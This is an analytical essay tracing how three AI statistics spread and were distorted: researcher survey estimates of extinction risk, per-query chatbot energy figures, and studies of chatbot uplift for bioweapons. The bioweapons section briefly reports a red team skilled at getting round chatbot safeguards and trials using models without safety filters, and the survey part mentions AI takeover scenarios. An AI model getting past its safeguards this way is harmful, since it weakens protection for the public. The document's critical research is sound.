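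Other reports dropped the words "at least". FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) has them in the headline, but the article reports that almost 58 per cent of respondents "said there's a 5% chance". Those respondents had put the chance at 5 per cent or more, some at far more. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) kept "or greater". It also kept the condition that AI must first become more intelligent than people, which most of the other reports left out.

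The organisers had encouraged the shorter version. AI Impacts' post kept "extinction or similar", but Grace and colleagues headed the relevant part of their paper "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", even though none of their questions was about extinction alone. Grace has since conceded that this can mislead. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to critics published in October 2025, she explains that the team wanted to include any scenario that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent is for literal extinction. She thinks the share may be low, because some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. She also thinks "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

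The most serious fault in the "half of AI researchers" claim is that it treats answers about extinction or loss of control as answers about extinction alone, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that. A researcher who expects AI systems to gradually take over the running of the world, with people alive and comfortable but no longer in charge, could have answered 20 per cent while thinking the chance of extinction was close to zero.

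### Who answered and who did not

Critics have worried most about the 85 per cent of researchers who didn't reply in 2023. If people who fear AI were more willing to take part, the results would overstate researchers' concern. The survey team tried to prevent this by writing to every author they could reach instead of letting people share a link, and by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, since a trial had shown that payment raised the response rate.

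AI Impacts' reply to the objection about people dropping out works well for 2023. Even if the least worried 5 per cent had left early, and the least worried 5 per cent of the rest had skipped the direct question, the medians would still be 5 per cent. Grace also answers the complaint that only a handful of people saw the extinction questions. In 2023, 97 per cent of participants answered the broader question and 95 per cent answered one of the three direct ones. Grace writes that the earlier surveys were very similar, but the famous claim came from 2022, when the matching figures were lower, at 76 and 42 per cent.

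Bias from people who never opened the survey is harder to assess. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 per cent as common. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer. Women generally gave less weight to extreme outcomes, while those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10 per cent on the direct questions, compared with 5 per cent for Europeans and North Americans, so these gaps in the sample push the result in opposite directions. The comparison can't show whether non-respondents had different opinions from respondents of the same sex, country and job.

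Grace's best argument that the 5 per cent median does not come from committed worriers rests on respondents who had hardly considered the subject. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had a median of 5 per cent on the direct questions, the same as everyone else. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to warn others about extinction.

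The result for people who had thought a lot is less clear. Grace and colleagues give this group a median of 9 per cent on the direct questions. A table in their appendix shows a much wider gap on the broader question, with 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of those who had thought little. This table is almost certainly wrong. The next table gives both groups a median of 5 per cent, which is impossible if 71 per cent of one group were above 10. The first table also implies that about 1,000 people in these two groups answered above 10 per cent. Only about 1,030 of all respondents answered 10 per cent or more, which would leave almost nobody among the 900 or more who had thought a moderate amount. Anyone who quoted the 71 per cent, for example to argue that people become worried once they study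 the matter, would be citing the paper accurately but probably spreading an error.

The argument about respondents who had thought little about the question is good evidence that worried researchers did not dominate the sample. But it also creates a problem for AI Impacts, because if people who have never considered a question give the same answer as people who have, the answer may depend more on the question than on any knowledge of AI.

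### Questions, experts and funders

Several researchers interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected to those that required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He said the questions did not specify how AI might cause extinction, and that such vague talk distracted people from urgent existing problems.

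Dietterich's objection applies to the broader question but not to the three direct ones, which don't include the assumption. Contrary to what he feared, fewer people answered 10 per cent or more when the question included the assumption (38 per cent) than when it didn't (41 to 51 per cent). Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. The question about control names a cause, but only in the most general terms, and the others name nothing beyond "AI advances".

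Grace told Scientific American that there ought to be at least one survey of researchers about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Her team tested four wordings of the question, and the answers changed only a little. All four required respondents to type in a percentage, however, and other researchers have found that the answer format can matter enormously. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million.

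AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Many people also gave 10 per cent or far more, and they can't all have been trying to express tiny numbers. Grace adds that she knows of only one experiment that has found the effect. These are good answers to the idea that people misreported their beliefs, but they don't show that respondents had a settled belief to report.

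Surveys by other teams give some idea of how much the answer depends on who is answering. Grace and colleagues list several:

| Respondents | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 524 machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Extremely bad effect, e.g. extinction | 2% |
| 88 people with strong records in forecasting contests, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% for AI experts, 2% for the others |
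| 15 experts on existential risk in general, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |

The figures for 2022 may be lower partly because the question was narrower, covering only extinction and only this century. But the forecasters' answer was about an eighth of the AI experts' answer to the same question.

Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the fact-check), criticised the team for leaving out conferences on AI ethics, where researchers might have put other dangers first. She also suspected that senior people with full inboxes would ignore the invitation, as she had, and that juniors would be overrepresented. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average author, but those who did reply gave much the same answers as everybody else. In the whole sample,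 57.8 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more, compared with 56.3 per cent of people with over 10,000 citations and 48 per cent of those with at least 20 years in their field. Grace and colleagues have no similar comparison for specialists in AI ethics.

The other complaint was about funding. AI Impacts has received money from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both finance work on the dangers of AI, paid for these two surveys. In the AI Impacts post, Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she had no need to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. Nobody has shown that the funders influenced the answers, and anyone can check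 the questions and the anonymised data. But funders can affect which surveys exist. Without donors who worry about extinction, there might have been no large survey with a question about it, and so no 5 per cent figure.

Dietterich also doubted whether guesses about the distant future tell anyone much about the real risk, and Grace largely agrees with him on this point. She describes the answers as rough estimates that probably aren't reliable forecasts. She thinks they are useful because they disprove something people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The evidence supports this claim, which is much smaller than the one in most headlines.

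### The 3 per cent figure

People who think the fear of extinction is overblown also cite a survey figure. It comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey run from University College London in June and July 2024. The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on an online archive since 2020 and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random. They analysed answers from 4,260 people in 92 countries, about three-quarters of whom worked in universities or research organisations.

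Most of the survey was multiple choice, but people answered one question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", in their own words. The team received 3,718 answers and assigned each by hand to up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth at 3.4 per cent, or about 126 people.

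O'Donovan and colleagues accurately summarise this as 3 per cent of researchers who "prioritise existential risks". Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, went further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not". In the text she says, more carefully, that 3 per cent were "most worried" about the existential threat. Someone who saw only the title would think the other 97 per cent were not concerned.

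A blog, Intelligibberish, then repeated the error in its headline, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. The line below it correctly describes existential risk as the top concern of almost nobody, but the post later refers to "the fact that most researchers aren't worried about existential risk", which the UCL survey did not find. The post also describes the 3 per cent as a share of "the people actually building the systems", although O'Donovan and colleagues had included social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it.

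The same reasoning would wrongly imply that 96 per cent of AI researchers don't care about privacy, because only 4 per cent of the answers were about it. In another part of the survey, O'Donovan and colleagues let people choose several harms from a list, and the use of personal data without consent was among the three that researchers chose most often. The question about a single worry produced low numbers for every topic because there were 51 categories and most people named one or two things.

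The categories also make the figure smaller than it might have been. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" (4 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) separately, whereas the AI Impacts survey questions included inability to control AI as a cause and disempowerment as part of the outcome. Adding these two categories to existential risk gives at most 8.4 per cent, since some answers may fall into more than one of them. Including the categories for safety and advanced AI would raise the limit to 12 per cent, still a minority. Merging other categories also produces a larger share, as when the team combined four kinds of harmful or careless use and got nearly 25 per cent of all answers.

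The UCL survey has the same kinds of weakness as the survey it was meant to correct. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started. The 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3 per cent of those invited, compared with 15 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023. They did not pay respondents, and they concede that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. They also do not report that a second person coded the answers independently, which matters because an answer about AI escaping human control could be coded as existential risk, alignment, safety or all three.

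Each team has criticised the other. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and hides how much they disagree. AI Impacts faults the UCL survey for its low response rate and for dropping a fifth of the completed forms. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept only completed forms from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent page, which presumably explains why the others were dropped. Neither team was neutral. AI Impacts has the funders already described, and the UCL researchers present their result as a "corrective" to AI safety's attention to speculative risks.

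### Why both results can be right

The AI Impacts figure is a probability, and the UCL figure is a share of people, so both can be correct for the same group of researchers. For example, if 50 out of 100 researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will end human civilisation, and the other 50 think there is none, the AI Impacts method would show that half of researchers gave at least 10 per cent. If 47 of the first 50 are more worried about misinformation, perhaps because it is already happening, the UCL method would show that 3 per cent were most worried about extinction.

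The AI Impacts data support this explanation. In 2023 Grace's team also asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, and 86 per cent of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh, though more than 30 per cent thought each scenario deserved at least substantial concern. Researchers in the UCL survey similarly put catastrophe below misinformation.

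Most researchers in both surveys were optimistic about AI. In the UCL survey 87 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks or balanced them. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey 68 per cent thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. In the same survey 55 per cent of those asked said that people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstanding, which is compatible with believing there is a small chance of disaster.

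Neither figure describes what researchers think now. The AI Impacts answers date from October 2023 and the UCL answers from the summer of 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than today's. Opinions can move in either direction. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of AI Impacts respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, even though they expected human-level machines 13 years sooner.

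## The energy used by a chatbot query

Engineers can measure the electricity a chatbot uses, unlike the chance of extinction. But until mid-2025 the companies that run the biggest chatbots published almost no measurements, so outsiders made estimates. The most widely spread estimate was that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours (Wh), ten times as much as a Google search. Three watt-hours would light a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes.

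### Ten times 0.3

The figure for a search comes from a blog post that Google (2009) published to rebut an exaggerated press claim that a typical search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle. Urs Hölzle, a senior executive, estimated that a search used 0.3 Wh, including work done beforehand such as building the search index. The estimate describes search as it worked in 2009.

The "ten times" figure comes from John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In February 2023 he told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. He was talking about money. The Reuters story, which VOA also ran as *Google Grits Over AI Costs*, was about how chatbots might affect Alphabet's profits. It attributed the extra expense mainly to the billions of dollars spent on chips, and also to electricity.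 Hennessy expected the expense to fall, and called it "a couple year problem at worst".

Alex de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a commentary in the journal *Joule*, multiplied the two numbers:

0.3 Wh per search × 10 = 3 Wh per chatbot exchange

This treats a ratio of costs as a ratio of energy. De Vries's second calculation used an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT. Running all day at their full power of 6.5 kilowatts each, these servers would use 564 megawatt-hours. Dividing that by an estimated 195 million requests a day gives 2.9 Wh, which de Vries called the most that a request would take.

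People who have looked into the claim disagree about which calculation it came from. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Hennessy, who had no connection with OpenAI or its computing supplier, Microsoft. The 2025 article *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, traces it to SemiAnalysis.

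De Vries used both Hennessy's and SemiAnalysis's estimates and noted that they agreed, but the agreement is weak support. Hennessy gave a round number for cost, not energy. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis assumed that ChatGPT wrote 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) per reply, or about 1,500 words. Replies in a large collection of real chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270 tokens.

### From "at most" to every request

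The International Energy Agency put a ChatGPT request at roughly 2.9 Wh in January 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030*. That May, *Powering Intelligence* (2024), from the American non-profit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gave 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 Wh for a search in its key messages. It kept "estimated" but dropped de Vries's "at most". In June, The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited the tenfold comparison to EPRI and the bank Goldman Sachs.

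The figure 2.9 is the exact result of de Vries's second calculation, which suggests that all three sources relied on the same estimate from early 2023. A reader could easily have taken them for independent authorities.

The wording also became firmer. AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025) cites the IEA for the claim that "every request" to ChatGPT consumes 2.9 Wh. De Vries had given that figure as an upper limit on the average. AFP presented the limit as a fact, the kind of change Greenberg called transmutation. It also applied the average to every request, which implies that a one-line question uses as much energy as a long essay.

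Journalists also used the figure of 2.9 Wh per request to calculate others. In an article for Euronews, Trindade Pereira (2025) multiplied it by 9 billion searches a day and reported an *additional* demand of nearly 10 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours) a year. The result, 9.5 TWh, is the total demand. The additional demand would be about 8.5 TWh, because each search already uses 0.3 Wh.

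### The audit of 100 news articles

To find out how often the press repeated the figure, Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and read 100 articles published by 11 April 2025. Fifty-three gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison. Another 22 gave a different precise number for a ChatGPT query, often converted into households or light bulbs, and the researchers think most of these probably came from the 3 Wh figure. Eleven gave only totals for data centres, and eight covered other topics. Five called for caution or more openness and told readers the true figure was unknown.

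Luccioni and colleagues conclude that 75 per cent of the articles relayed estimates "without mentioning uncertainties or even citing the sources". The part about sources can't be quite right. Their 75 is the sum of the 53 and the 22, so it includes every article with a figure for a single query. But their example of the 53 is an article by Trindade Pereira, who names EPRI as her source and calls the figure an estimate. They give no separate count of articles that named a source. Their finding that only five in 100 articles warned their readers is firmer.

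One of the researchers classified the articles, and the paper mentions no second reader. The search terms also favoured articles about ChatGPT's energy use, so 53 per cent is not the share for all reporting on AI and electricity. Without the articles' dates, the audit can't show how many journalists repeated the energy estimate after Epoch AI had disputed it, and that repetition is what would make the estimate a zombie statistic.

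Luccioni and colleagues also examined a claim favourable to AI, that it could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 10 per cent. They traced it to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent by 2030. BCG did not publish its calculation and said it had relied on experience with clients. A later BCG report, commissioned by Google, repeated the range.

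### Newer figures and what they count

Epoch AI estimated the energy of a query from the computing it requires. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each of its active parameters, the internal numbers it uses to produce text. For GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters and a reply of 500 tokens:

500 × 2 × 100 billion = 100 trillion operations

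A leading chip of the time could do almost 1,000 trillion operations a second, but Epoch AI assumed it achieved only a tenth of that in practice, so a reply would take about one second. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, the chip would draw about 1,050 watts, which comes to about 0.3 Wh over one second. OpenAI had not published the model's size, and Epoch AI says other assumptions could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Its estimate makes 3 Wh unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

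In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average query used about 0.34 Wh (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not explain how the figure was worked out. Two months later, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reported measurements from the computers that serve Google's Gemini chatbot. The most recent figure is from *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide published by Epoch AI.

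| Source | Energy per query | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| de Vries | 2.9–3 Wh | An average ChatGPT request in early 2023, with servers at full power |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 Wh | A typical GPT-4o text reply, with server and building overheads but no training |
| Altman | 0.34 Wh | An "average query", with no method given |
| Elsworth and colleagues | 0.24 Wh | The median Gemini text prompt in May 2025, including idle machines and cooling but not training, outside networks or users' devices |
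| Ostrovsky | 0.6 Wh | A 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model |

Ostrovsky's estimate includes development and the others don't, so the rise from 0.3 to 0.6 Wh doesn't mean that chatbots became less efficient. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.24 Wh, but 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI chips, and only in Google's most efficient data centres. They also point out that two research groups measured the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and got results that differed sixfold.

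Google's number is the best documented in the table, but outsiders can't check it because it depends on the company's internal records, and Google gains from a low figure. Elsworth and colleagues ranked Google's models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so the figure isn't a median of individual prompts' energy use. They chose a median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy. That is sensible for describing typical use, but calculating total energy from the number of prompts requires the mean, which they don't report. If 99 prompts used 0.24 Wh each and one used 24 Wh, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the mean about 0.48 Wh.

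Google reports that the median energy used by a Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through changes to the models. That implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024, when EPRI published its 2.9 Wh estimate. EPRI's figure may therefore have been too low for one major chatbot at the time, though people now dismiss it as ten times too high. Gemini isn't ChatGPT, and Google's earlier models may have been unusually wasteful, but 3 Wh wasn't necessarily an absurd estimate in 2024. Part of the gap between the old and new estimates comes from the inflated reply length assumed in the old one, and part from better chips and models.

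Old irrigation data could look current for decades because farming changes slowly, but a figure for a chatbot's energy use can be out of date within a year. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold annually in recent years. Journalists attributed the 2.9 Wh figure to the IEA, which now estimates that answering all conventional internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 4 TWh.

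Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, observes that the figures for a typical text query seem to have converged around 0.3 Wh. In 2009, Google gave the same figure for a search. Search has changed since then, so the match doesn't show that a chatbot query now uses the same energy as a search.

### Long documents, reasoning and agents

The low figure is now easy to misuse. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, applies 0.2 Wh per chatbot request to an imagined future in which a billion people each use ten AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its requests can be very different from a typed question.

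Requests from coding agents are usually much longer than chatbot queries. Epoch AI estimated that a query with an input of 10,000 tokens would take around 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40 Wh. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data on a coding agent, GitHub Copilot, whose median request contained 68,000 tokens, compared with 750 to 1,050 for a chatbot. But the system had already processed about 63,000 of those tokens for earlier requests and stored the results, so it had to process only 5,000 new ones. Scaling up a chatbot query's energy use in proportion to input length would therefore greatly overestimate the energy used by such a request.

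Longer outputs also use more energy, and reasoning models produce them by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. In the tests reported in *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), turning on extended reasoning produced 21 to 75 per cent more tokens per problem at almost the same energy per token. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models that scored above 80 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, used 1.5 to 50 Wh per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. The AIME figures cover only the graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation, so total energy use is higher.

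An agent also makes many requests for one task, and some attempts fail. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) cites an experiment by Panigrahy and Tyagi, who divided the energy used by all attempts by the number of goals achieved. Agents used about four times as much energy per success as a single request did on the same tasks. They used less than a single request when they could use a tool instead of generating a long text.

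*Where Does the Energy Go?* reports a much larger ratio, with an agent using 63 times as much energy per token written as a fully loaded server. That experiment ran the agent's steps one after another, leaving chips idle while tools ran. A company with many customers could probably use that idle time to serve other requests, so 63 shouldn't be repeated as a general figure the way "ten times" has been. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored and suggests measuring energy per successful task.

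### Five cars

An older claim is that training one AI model, which means building it from data before anyone uses it, emits as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. Nine of the 100 articles in the audit repeated this claim. It comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (natural language processing). Strubell also co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, which describes what happened to the figure.

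The largest of several emissions estimates by Strubell and colleagues, 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, was for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs to find the best. They based it on a search published by Google researchers, assuming typical hardware and average American electricity. Their lowest estimate for training one ordinary model was 12 kilograms, about 24,000 times less. A tweet publicising the paper included a table with the five-cars comparison, and news outlets then applied the comparison to AI training in general.

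In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues recalculated the emissions of Google's architecture search in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. Three of them, David So, Quoc Le and Chen Liang, had carried out the search and knew what it had involved. The new figure was far lower than the 2019 estimate because Google's equipment was more efficient than average and the search had tested designs on a smaller task. The public claim therefore relied on an estimate that was too high and wrongly applied it to ordinary models.

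The five-car figure was too high for an ordinary model in 2019, but it is too low for the largest models trained since. Luccioni and colleagues report that training Google's open Gemma family of models emitted 1,248 tonnes, more than four times the estimate for the search, and that Meta's Llama 3 family emitted 11,390 tonnes, 40 times as much. A better general figure is hard to produce because companies often publish nothing about training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists ten companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models.

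### Total electricity demand

The energy used by a single query is weak evidence of whether AI is a serious burden on the electricity supply, though people cite it on both sides of that argument. In early 2025 ChatGPT users were sending about a billion messages a day. Epoch AI calculated that answering them took about 12.5 megawatts at 0.3 Wh each, and at 3 Wh it would have taken 125. Ostrovsky reports that AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts, or at least 20,000 megawatts, by mid-2026. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly tripled by then, but even three times 125 megawatts would be less than 2 per cent of 20,000.

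The rest goes to training, agents, images and video, and other companies' systems. Ostrovsky adds that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training of the models they release. Someone who cites 0.3 Wh to show that AI's energy use is trivial leaves all of this out.

The IEA says that data centres of all kinds used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Ostrovsky says that AI uses a few per cent of American power, less than lighting does, but that the power data centres need has been roughly doubling each year. Lower costs per query may not slow this growth, since they can encourage people to use AI more.

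De Vries made that argument in 2023, in a commentary mainly about total demand. He warned against both extreme optimism and extreme pessimism, and thought Google was unlikely to turn every search into a chatbot exchange soon. From expected sales of AI servers, he projected that those shipped in 2027 could use 85 to 134 TWh a year. Twenty gigawatts running for a year would use 175 TWh.

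## The claim that chatbots help people make biological weapons

By 2023, AI companies, researchers and policy groups were warning that chatbots could help people with little training make biological weapons. Nobody can test this directly, and biological attacks are so rare that past cases provide little evidence.

Researchers need to know the uplift, meaning how much more often people succeed with a chatbot than with the internet alone. If 10 people in 100 complete a difficult task using the internet, and 15 in 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot, the chatbot has raised the success rate 1.5-fold. A researcher who tested only people with chatbots couldn't tell whether the chatbot had helped, hindered or made no difference. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group, and researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use a chatbot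 may already be better at the task.

### Eight references in a policy paper

Early claims about biological risk rarely came with such a comparison, as 1a3orn (2023) found in *Propaganda or Science* by following the references in one policy paper. 1a3orn is a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI often debate it. The policy paper was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous, at least at first, to release for anyone to download and modify, partly because malicious users could remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons.

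1a3orn looked for evidence that chatbots provide information people could not easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Seger and colleagues mostly relied on the documents they cited to support both points. 1a3orn names eight of these documents, and treated two papers on chemistry software and a statement from a biosecurity meeting as background. Three others came from AI companies or reported what a company's chief executive had said. Only two were papers by scientists about chatbots and biological weapons.

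*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which non-scientist students on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour testing whether chatbots would help an untrained person cause a pandemic. Soice and colleagues thought the answers were alarming and concluded that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little or no training. But they had no comparison group trying the same task with a search engine. 1a3orn ran a handful of searches and thought most of the information was easy to find. Those searches were not a controlled test either, but they show why the missing comparison matters.

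Seger and colleagues cited the exercise twice. The statement from the biosecurity meeting and the other scientific paper also cite it, so three citation paths led from the policy paper to the same hour in a classroom, a small example of what Greenberg called amplification. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited it to support the unqualified statement that "AIs will increase the number of people who could commit acts of bioterrorism". This time the wording did not become much stronger with repetition, because Soice and colleagues had already overstated their claim by writing that chatbots "will" widen access.

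The other scientific paper, Sandbrink (2023), *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, contains no experiment. 1a3orn quotes Sandbrink calling it an open question how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching such subjects, and complains that Seger and colleagues cited the paper without mentioning this doubt. The complaint is only partly fair. Seger and colleagues wrote only that highly capable models "could" make biological weapons easier to obtain. In another version of Sandbrink's paper, the sentence that raises the doubt goes on to argue that current or future chatbots could do better than search engines.

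Two of the company references, an Anthropic blog post and a newspaper report of its chief executive's testimony to Congress, summarised research that Anthropic had not published. So five of the eight documents lead back, at least in part, to the classroom exercise or to evidence that readers could not see.

### Replies to the audit

Many of the replies under *Propaganda or Science* came from people who worked in the field. One was from a researcher at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, who had helped write a second study of the same kind, which 1a3orn had also criticised. The researcher agreed that a comparison with Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the study did not show that the open models of the day increased the risk from non-experts. The team had considered a comparison beforehand and decided against it. The researcher still thought that later models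 would increase the risk, because a chatbot can explain difficult material as a tutor would, and suggested that anyone who doubted this should also be willing to bet that chatbots would do nothing for drug research.

One of the policy paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the literature it cited and of how strongly it made its case. 1a3orn had treated the paper as representative of the field partly because "lots of AI policy people" had praised it. Another commenter pointed out that the four people whose comments 1a3orn linked to were all among its co-authors, so 1a3orn had also mistaken one source for several. The co-author who had accepted the criticism added that none of those comments praised the paper as good and thoughtful.

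Other commenters objected that 1a3orn had misdescribed the paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. Seger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were too risky or making any prediction about the next generation. But in the main text they called it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could pose extreme risks, and urged developers and governments to act now. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, because one can advise precaution without predicting harm, but a legislator who missed the footnote would probably read the paper as a warning about models that were nearly ready.

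1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in the chain, and suggested that it might have wanted research just good enough for a footnote. A commenter who worked for a group funded by Open Philanthropy said they had known it to ask for a particular project only once, and that project had nothing to do with biology. Another commenter noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher wrote the paper 1a3orn used to argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

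### RAND's planning exercise

In *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a discussion of the audit on another forum, one commenter noted that RAND, an American research organisation, was already writing up a controlled experiment that compared teams with and without chatbots. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported the results that January in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*.

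Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two others each had a different chatbot as well, with these conditions assigned at random. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Experts in biology and security then scored how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale. Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

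The p-value for the difference was 0.64, so gaps at least this large would be common even if chatbots had no effect. But the exercise compared only four teams with eight. A rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Teams also differed by much more than the 0.22-point gap. Internet-only teams scored from 2.99 to 4.32, though the scenarios were not equally hard. An extra team, skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, got the highest score. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With half a point taken off, it would have scored lower than the best of the other plans. Mouton and colleagues attributed the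 team's success to careful reading of academic papers.

One of the two chatbots refused many questions, so the exercise is weak evidence about open models with their safeguards removed, which Seger and colleagues feared. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought RAND's conclusion that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by such groups might be an overstatement, since the teams had only written plans. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself. They limited the finding to chatbots as of summer 2023 and wrote that they had not measured how far those chatbots fell short.

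The report also contains an error that favours sceptics. Terrorists used a biological weapon in 36 of 209,706 recorded attacks over fifty years, which the report gives as 0.0001 per cent. The correct share is about 0.017 per cent, roughly 170 times as high, though still very small.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work instead of plans. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks representing the skills that worry biosecurity experts. The staff who judged the results did not know which group anyone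 was in. The chatbots were leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests.

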